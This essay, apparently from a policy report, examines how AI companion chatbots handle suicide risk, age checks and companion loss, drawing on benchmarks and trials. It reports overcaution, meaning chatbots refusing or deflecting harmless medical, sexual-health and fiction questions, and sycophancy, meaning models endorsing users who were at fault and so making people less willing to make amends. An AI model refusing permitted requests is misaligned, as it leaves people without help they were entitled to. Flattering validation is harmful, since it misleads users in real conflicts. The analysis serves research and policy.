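Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a chatbot requests it could safely answer and counting how many it refuses. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, uses 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts with its original safety instructions. OR-Bench, published the same year by Cui and colleagues, used AI to generate 80,000 harmless prompts of this kind. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, and a question about a Python process is not much like a conversation with a companion chatbot.

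Recent results suggest that leading models now rarely refuse mental health conversations outright. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patients, and Claude Fable 5 refused three. No other model refused any.

That count covers only refusals with no answer. A chatbot that responds to a question about antidepressants with "please talk to a professional" has given the user almost no information, but its reply would count as an answer. Software that searches for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" can also miss such replies, so some researchers have another AI model judge whether a reply is a refusal. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), which compares models with Australian professional ethics for mental health, uses both methods. Models that produced more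 refusal phrases often scored lower on ethics, especially those specialised in mental health.

Stamatis and colleagues measured a subtler kind of avoidance by asking each model 30 questions about suicide 100 times and recording how often it answered directly. When clinicians had rated a question as very low risk, such as how many people die by suicide each year, three GPT-5 models answered directly every time, Gemini 3 Flash 53% of the time and Ash 5%. Asking why someone wants to know, instead of answering, can be kind, but it is little help to a student writing a report.

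A chatbot that rarely refuses questions about mental health may still refuse more often on sexuality or fiction, where operators often have separate rules. OpenAI's rule against discussing suicide in creative writing with teenagers would affect a short story but none of the medical questions above. A fair test would include a teenager asking how to come out to his parents and a novelist writing a funeral scene. It would also have to use the finished app with a teenage account, because testing the underlying model may never trigger the rules the operator has added.

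### Whether safer chatbots still refuse more

In the OR-Bench results, the models that rejected the most toxic prompts also tended to reject the most harmless ones. More recent evidence suggests that this trade-off is no longer fixed. On the questions about suicide, neither Ash nor Gemini 3 Flash directly answered any that clinicians had rated as high risk, but Gemini directly answered ten times as many of the very low-risk ones as Ash did. In that test, Ash's extra caution with harmless questions did not make it safer on the high-risk ones. Ash did do better on a separate set of self-harm prompts, where 0.4% of its answers were harmful, compared with 8.2% of Gemini's.

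Anthropic's tests of its 2026 models gave mixed results. Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also rarely over-refused, but Anthropic found some regressions in how they responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, which it largely dealt with by changing the instructions on Claude.ai. Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused either, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. So a developer can do well on both measures, but a low over-refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a model will respond well to dangerous conversations.

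*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight mostly small models on thousands of social media posts about suicide and self-harm. Phi-4-mini avoided engaging with 21–28% of the posts and Llama-3.1-8B with 9–19%, while most of the others hardly ever refused. But many replies that did engage had other faults, such as ignoring the distress or giving false information.

The researchers then told the models which signs of suicide risk each post contained, as a classifier might. With this information, Llama refused to answer 1% of posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, down from 13%, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 56% to 72%.

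Next, they gave the models a protocol that clinicians had helped write. It sets out three levels of concern and explains how to acknowledge distress, check whether the person is safe, and connect them with help. With both the protocol and the labels, 2–3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. The models that had refused most often also refused less. Results were similar without the labels, so most of the improvement came from the protocol.

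Goel and colleagues also found a pattern of activity in two of the models that helps cause refusals, and switched it off. Refusals nearly disappeared in Llama, but the share of faulty replies to the Reddit posts in this test rose from 48% to 72%. Simply suppressing refusals therefore leads to more bad answers, while telling a model how to respond can reduce both. An AI judge graded the replies. Each reply answered a single post, so the gains may be smaller in long conversations. Still, an operator that hasn't tried written clinical guidance, which costs very little, will find it hard to argue that refusal is its only reasonable precaution.

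### What a false flag costs

An operator doesn't have to treat every flag the same way. In the ChatGPT example, there are seven false flags for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps each correctly flagged person more than seven times as much as it harms each wrongly flagged one.

| Response | Cost of a false flag | Benefit when the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler tone or a more careful model | A slightly slower or stiffer reply | Better answers, if the model knows what to do |
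| Hotline details beside a full answer | A moment's irritation | A route to human help |
| Alert to a parent | Lost privacy and possibly a family conflict | Help from someone nearby, if home is safe |
| Locked conversation | Loss of the chatbot until someone lifts the lock | Uncertain, and possibly harmful |

The first two responses pass this test easily. In 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). This does little harm if the user was only quoting a sad song. Claude can also display crisis resources without locking the conversation. Common Sense Media (2026) tested it with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17 and found that it offered them when testers signalled self-harm, even if they pushed back or changed the subject.

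An operator can't take back an alert to a parent. If it told eight sets of parents that their child might be suicidal, and seven of the children had been writing essays or complaining about exams, parents might start ignoring the alerts. Alerts therefore need a much higher threshold than banners, as they have under SB 1119. An operator can use one detector for both, showing the banner at a low score and sending the alert only at a high one.

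### Halting replies until a human has looked

AB 1988, a 2026 California bill by Assembly member Gail Pellerin, proposed the most restrictive response in the table. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an operator would have had to monitor conversations for "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. After the first one, the chatbot would warn the user and give details of the 988 crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The moderator could then end the pause, suspend or cancel the account, or notify other people or the authorities.

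Supporters argued that a pause interrupts rumination and gives people a reason to contact a human, and that timely human help can reduce the danger within minutes. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommended supporting the bill. The California State Assembly's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that three Assembly committees approved it with no votes against. The one registered opponent, a broadband trade group, objected to the definition of a companion chatbot, not to the pause. The bill passed the Assembly, but GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that Pellerin cancelled its final Senate committee hearing in June.

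Requiring two expressions protects less against false flags than it would if mistakes were random, because a detector that misreads one page of a novelist's suicide scene will probably misread the next. Suppose an operator has 20 million users in California, its detector has the same invented error rates as before, and a quarter of flagged users, rightly flagged or not, trigger it again within 72 hours. The operator would halt conversations for about 57,000 people a week, about 50,000 by mistake. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 270 full-time moderators. OpenAI could afford that. A small companion company would have far fewer cases, but would still need about five people to keep one on duty day and night.

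The bill set no deadline for the review. An earlier version had a fixed 20-minute pause with no human involved, which would have limited the harm from a mistake. The final version added human judgement, but a user could wait all night for it, even if she was in real danger. She would also already know from the first warning that the chatbot stops replying if she mentions suicide again.

Anthropic took the opposite approach when it gave Claude the ability to end abusive conversations. It told Claude not to end conversations with users who show signs they might hurt themselves, according to *Claude AI will end 'persistently harmful or abusive user interactions'*. This is closer to the suicide-prevention guidance that Goel and colleagues cite, which recommends acknowledging distress, staying engaged and connecting people with support.

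Human review is still valuable because a person can tell a novel from a plan more reliably than a classifier can. But people miss danger too. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Restricting an account may also fail to stop someone. According to the committee's analysis, OpenAI banned a user whose posts about gun violence its systems had flagged, but did not alert the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and OpenAI then discovered that she had opened another account.

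A better version of AB 1988 would send the second expression to a moderator immediately but let the chatbot keep replying under a clinical protocol while the user waits. The novelist would lose little, and a user in danger would still get replies. The operator could halt replies if its own tests showed the chatbot was likely to make things worse.

### Errors in age prediction

Age prediction has the same two kinds of error, but rarity is less of a problem because minors are much more common than suicidal users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and its software identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. The teenage version then has 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults, so two-thirds of its users belong there, while 1 million minors get the adult version.

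If the operator lowers its threshold, it might identify 97% of minors but misclassify 15% of adults as minors. It would protect another 700,000 minors and restrict another 9 million adults, or about 13 adults for each extra minor. That may be acceptable if an adult can correct the mistake in two minutes without handing over a passport. It is harder to accept if the teenage version refuses to help with a novel and the only way to correct the mistake is a face scan that the user doesn't trust.

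A wrong age estimate affects every conversation until someone corrects it, whereas a mistaken suicide flag may affect only one. The mistakes probably won't affect all groups equally. Software that infers age from behaviour may mistake a teacher who asks about homework all day for a child, or a 15-year-old who writes formally for an adult. Operators could publish error rates for different groups of users, along with how long people take to correct a mistake and how many give up trying.

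Mistakes about age also weaken the safeguards that depend on it. If the software recognises 90% of minors and the suicide detector identifies 95% of those in danger, parental alerts can cover at most about 86% of the cases they are meant for, assuming the errors are unrelated and every family has linked an account. The parents of a 15-year-old in the adult version get no alert, however accurate the suicide detector is. An operator can reduce that risk by giving adults the same hotline banner and careful replies, which inconvenience them little, and keeping age checks for the features that need them.

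## What users gain from companions and lose when they are restricted

The harm a false flag does depends on the value of the conversation it interrupts. In the earlier example of a self-harm filter, that value determined whether the duty of care required the filter. Psychologists have measured how talking to a companion affects people's mood, loneliness and relationships, though they don't assign values to conversations.

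### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary) among those who talked to the chatbot, about as much as among those who talked to a person. It didn't change significantly in the YouTube group, and it rose among people who did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one.

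In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Each session reduced loneliness by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. But loneliness also fell over the week in the group without a chatbot, and the gap between the groups didn't grow. The chatbot seems to have given people some relief after each conversation without making them steadily less lonely.

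Feeling a bit better until bedtime is a real benefit for someone who is alone on a Friday night, and they lose it when a mistaken flag ends the conversation.

### Effects over a month or a year

The largest trial suggests that the relief doesn't lead to better emotional health. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions improved mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, though this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, emotional health was the same in both groups, and the margin of error rules out an average difference of more than about 0.05 standard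 deviations.

This gives little support to either side of the debate. Making a chatbot less warm may take away less than its users think, but it also seems to prevent little measurable harm to the average adult.

Users' complaints may also overstate how long the loss lasts. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people liked the cold versions more than they had at first. However, nobody in the trial had lost a companion they had known for years.

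Kirk and colleagues also let some of the chatbots remember earlier conversations. Memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but it had no effect on their health and little on most other outcomes. New York and California both restrict memory for minors. This trial gives little support for those restrictions, at least if its results in adults also apply to minors.

A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI raises similar doubts about restricting personal conversations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants told to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Both differences were very small, with regression coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness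 (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.06 for dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5).

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it at the end of the trial. But they chose how long to use it, so growing loneliness may have led to the extra use. The trial also cannot show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed people overall, because it had no group without a chatbot.

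*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or, as a control, playing word games. It found no overall difference in social health or relationships. But with roughly 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than the relief De Freitas and colleagues measured after a single conversation.

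Longer studies have followed people who use chatbots by choice. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly reduce their connection to others. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

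Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive or personal use tended to have lower well-being and spend less time with other people in person. The link was very weak. Someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through continued use.

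Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot took the place of friends or whether people with fewer friends chatted more. Heavier users were also less likely to return for the second survey, so it may have missed some of the people most relevant to this question.

An average effect close to zero can hide large effects on a few people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. People in the trials also used chatbots much less than Tom does. He talks to his companion for three hours a day, while the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes.

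### What the adult studies leave open about minors

These trials and year-long surveys all studied adults, although most of the new laws protect minors. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) notes that as many as one in three teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person. A restriction could help any who would otherwise have told a parent, but any who would have told nobody would lose the only conversation they were going to have.

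Fraser and colleagues worry that long exposure to artificial intimacy could impair adolescents' ability to form relationships. This is plausible, but a four-week study of 40-year-olds can't test it. De Freitas, whose results are among the most favourable to companions, thinks that chatbots aimed at lonely young people or the elderly would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

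Researchers can't ethically give children a companion to see whether it harms them, but they could test the effects of restrictions. Operators in California must introduce SB 1119's time limits by July 2027. An operator could introduce the limits two months early for a randomly chosen half of its teenage users, then compare the two groups' sleep, loneliness and time with friends.

### What agreement does to people in a conflict

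The evidence of harm is stronger for sycophancy than for companionship in general. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study that California's legislators cited, 800 people discussed a real conflict they had had with someone in a live chat with an AI. Some got a chatbot that tended to endorse what they had done, and the rest got one that didn't. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

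In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be at fault. Reading one agreeable reply made them 21% less willing to make amends in one experiment and 28% less willing in the other.

Participants still preferred the agreeable replies, perhaps because they mistook agreement for good judgement. In one experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

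Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they later apologised. They also compared an agreeable chatbot with a more critical one, so part of the difference may come from the critical version making people more contrite. Still, the effect is fairly large for a single conversation.

The results suggest that many bans on flattery target the wrong thing. Neither a warm style nor telling people that an AI had written the reply made a significant difference to the effect. A law that makes chatbots colder or requires reminders that they aren't human would therefore leave this harm in place. So might a ban on praise, since a chatbot can validate someone without complimenting them. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you".

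It would be better to require operators to measure how often their chatbots side with a user whom most people would think was wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Operators should also measure the opposite error, since a girl whose classmates bully her shouldn't have to hear their side of the story every time she complains. Users would lose much less from this kind of rule than from refusals, because a chatbot can disagree with them and keep talking.

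### When a companion changes or disappears

Eom and colleagues separate ordinary annoyance from the risk of harm and from harm that has already happened. They put the distress of losing a companion in the last category, along with unwanted sexual or violent messages. On this view, an operator that removes a companion injures someone as well as withdrawing a benefit.

Several of the people they interviewed described the change in those terms. One said the switch to a new model felt like their companion "being ripped out of my arms". Another, who had lost access to GPT-4o in August 2025, admitted being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and found no warmth or compassion in its replacement. A user of Kindroid, a companion app, spent a stressful week trying to get a companion back after an update. Eom and colleagues also cite research on Replika's removal of erotic role play in 2023, in which users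 grieved because their companion no longer seemed the same individual.

Even if only a small share of users react like this, that can be a lot of people. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, which could have been several hundred thousand people.

None of these studies followed the teenagers Character.AI barred from open-ended chat, so they can't show how the loss affected minors. Zhang and colleagues were surveying the app's users at the time but included only adults.

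### Who bears the restrictions

Restrictions on dedicated companion apps probably affect lonely people more than restrictions on general assistants do. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's App Store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and that 89% of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness were positive. People who left after a bad experience may not have written a review.

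Isolated users may also be the ones who most need protection. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. The research can't establish that the companions caused this, but it means that the users with the strongest claim to safeguards also have the fewest people to turn to when a safeguard is triggered wrongly.

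Eom and colleagues interviewed one user who had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI. After the user expressed a feeling, ChatGPT's safety system took over, the tone of its replies changed and a blue badge appeared. The user experienced this as a punishment. Another user set off a filter by discussing female sexual health. A third preferred Gemini's fixed banners, which give legal and medical caveats without changing how the chatbot talks.

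These accounts show how a safeguard can put someone off, but not how often it does. Neither the interviews nor the trials measured whether restrictions harm disabled or LGBTQ users more than others. The studies also don't test the reasonable argument that a refusal may leave a gay teenager with nobody to ask.

They also don't show whether scripted crisis referrals lead people to help or teach them to stop mentioning suicide. In the interviews, several users accepted safeguards in a crisis but disliked losing the chatbot's usual tone. This weakly supports putting hotline details next to a full answer.

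An operator could compare full replies with short scripts without withholding a referral from anyone. Everyone who expressed suicidal thoughts would see the hotline details. A randomly chosen half would also get a full reply written under a clinical protocol, while the other half would get a short script. The operator could then count how many people in each group opened the crisis link. Counting later mentions of suicide would be less informative, because someone who stops mentioning it may have recovered or learned to hide it. To find out which, the operator would have to ask them, preferably through an independent researcher.

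### Two readings of grief

A user's grief when a companion changes can support opposite conclusions. It may show that the companion was valuable and the operator should have kept it, or that the user had become dependent, which a duty of care should have prevented.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to the second reading. People with the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. The sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, while the chatbot became less engaging and people felt less understood by it. Their health hadn't improved either, so people can apparently miss something that does them little good.

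Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person will come to want it more while liking it less. The figures imply that about 25% of people with the warm versions fitted this pattern, compared with about 21% of those with the cold ones. The pattern is based on survey answers and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

Grief over losing a relationship doesn't usually mean that the relationship was bad. A man who can't sleep after his wife dies had also come to depend on her, but people don't conclude that the marriage was a mistake. Fraser and colleagues note that AI companions often add to human relationships instead of replacing them, especially during stress or loss.

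How the user was doing before the change is a better guide to dependence. If Tom was going to his lectures, seeing his friends and talking to his companion for half an hour before bed, his distress at losing it would mostly show that he had enjoyed it. If he had given up lectures and couldn't sleep without it, the same distress would be better evidence of dependence.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define harm in a way that avoids choosing between the two readings. They say a companion harms someone who ends up worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A user who had two good years with a companion and then a miserable month may be better off than if it had never existed, but is worse off than if the operator had ended it more gently. Abrupt withdrawal is therefore harmful on either reading if a gentler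 ending was possible.

### Notice, gradual change and data export

Both readings support giving notice. A user who valued the companion can save what matters and look for a replacement, and a dependent user can arrange other support. Notice can be painful, since sadness in the trial rose most when people knew they were about to lose daily access. But 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and few of them felt worse afterwards unless they had the coldest version.

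New York's 2026 law prohibits a chatbot from suggesting to minors that it has human emotions, so a farewell to them would have to avoid phrases like "I'll miss you." It could still include practical information, such as "You can read your old conversations until March."

If the companion was valuable, the operator should phase in changes by keeping the old version for existing users for as long as it reasonably can. If users are dependent on it, the operator should first remove whatever draws them back, such as unprompted messages, and change the rest later. Small reductions in warmth may not help. Attachment in the trial peaked with moderately warm versions, so making a very effusive companion slightly less so could even strengthen attachment.

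If a model handles suicidal users badly, the operator should immediately move those conversations to a safer model. It could still give everyone else a few months' notice, but its detector will miss some users in danger, and the case for delay is weaker if it misses many.

Data export is the hardest of the three. A user who values a companion would want to take its memory and personality to another service, and one of the men Eom and colleagues interviewed said he would look for another platform if he lost his companion. But if Tom can do the same, his dependence may move to an operator with weaker safeguards. A reasonable compromise would be to let everyone download their conversations but let only adults export the companion's settings. Some users would still rebuild the companion from the transcripts, but most could keep them as mementos.

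Character.AI may soon have to decide whether to let teenagers download their conversations, because the proposed sale of its app leaves out minors' data. If they can't download them before the sale, they could lose the record of a relationship that the company has already ended.
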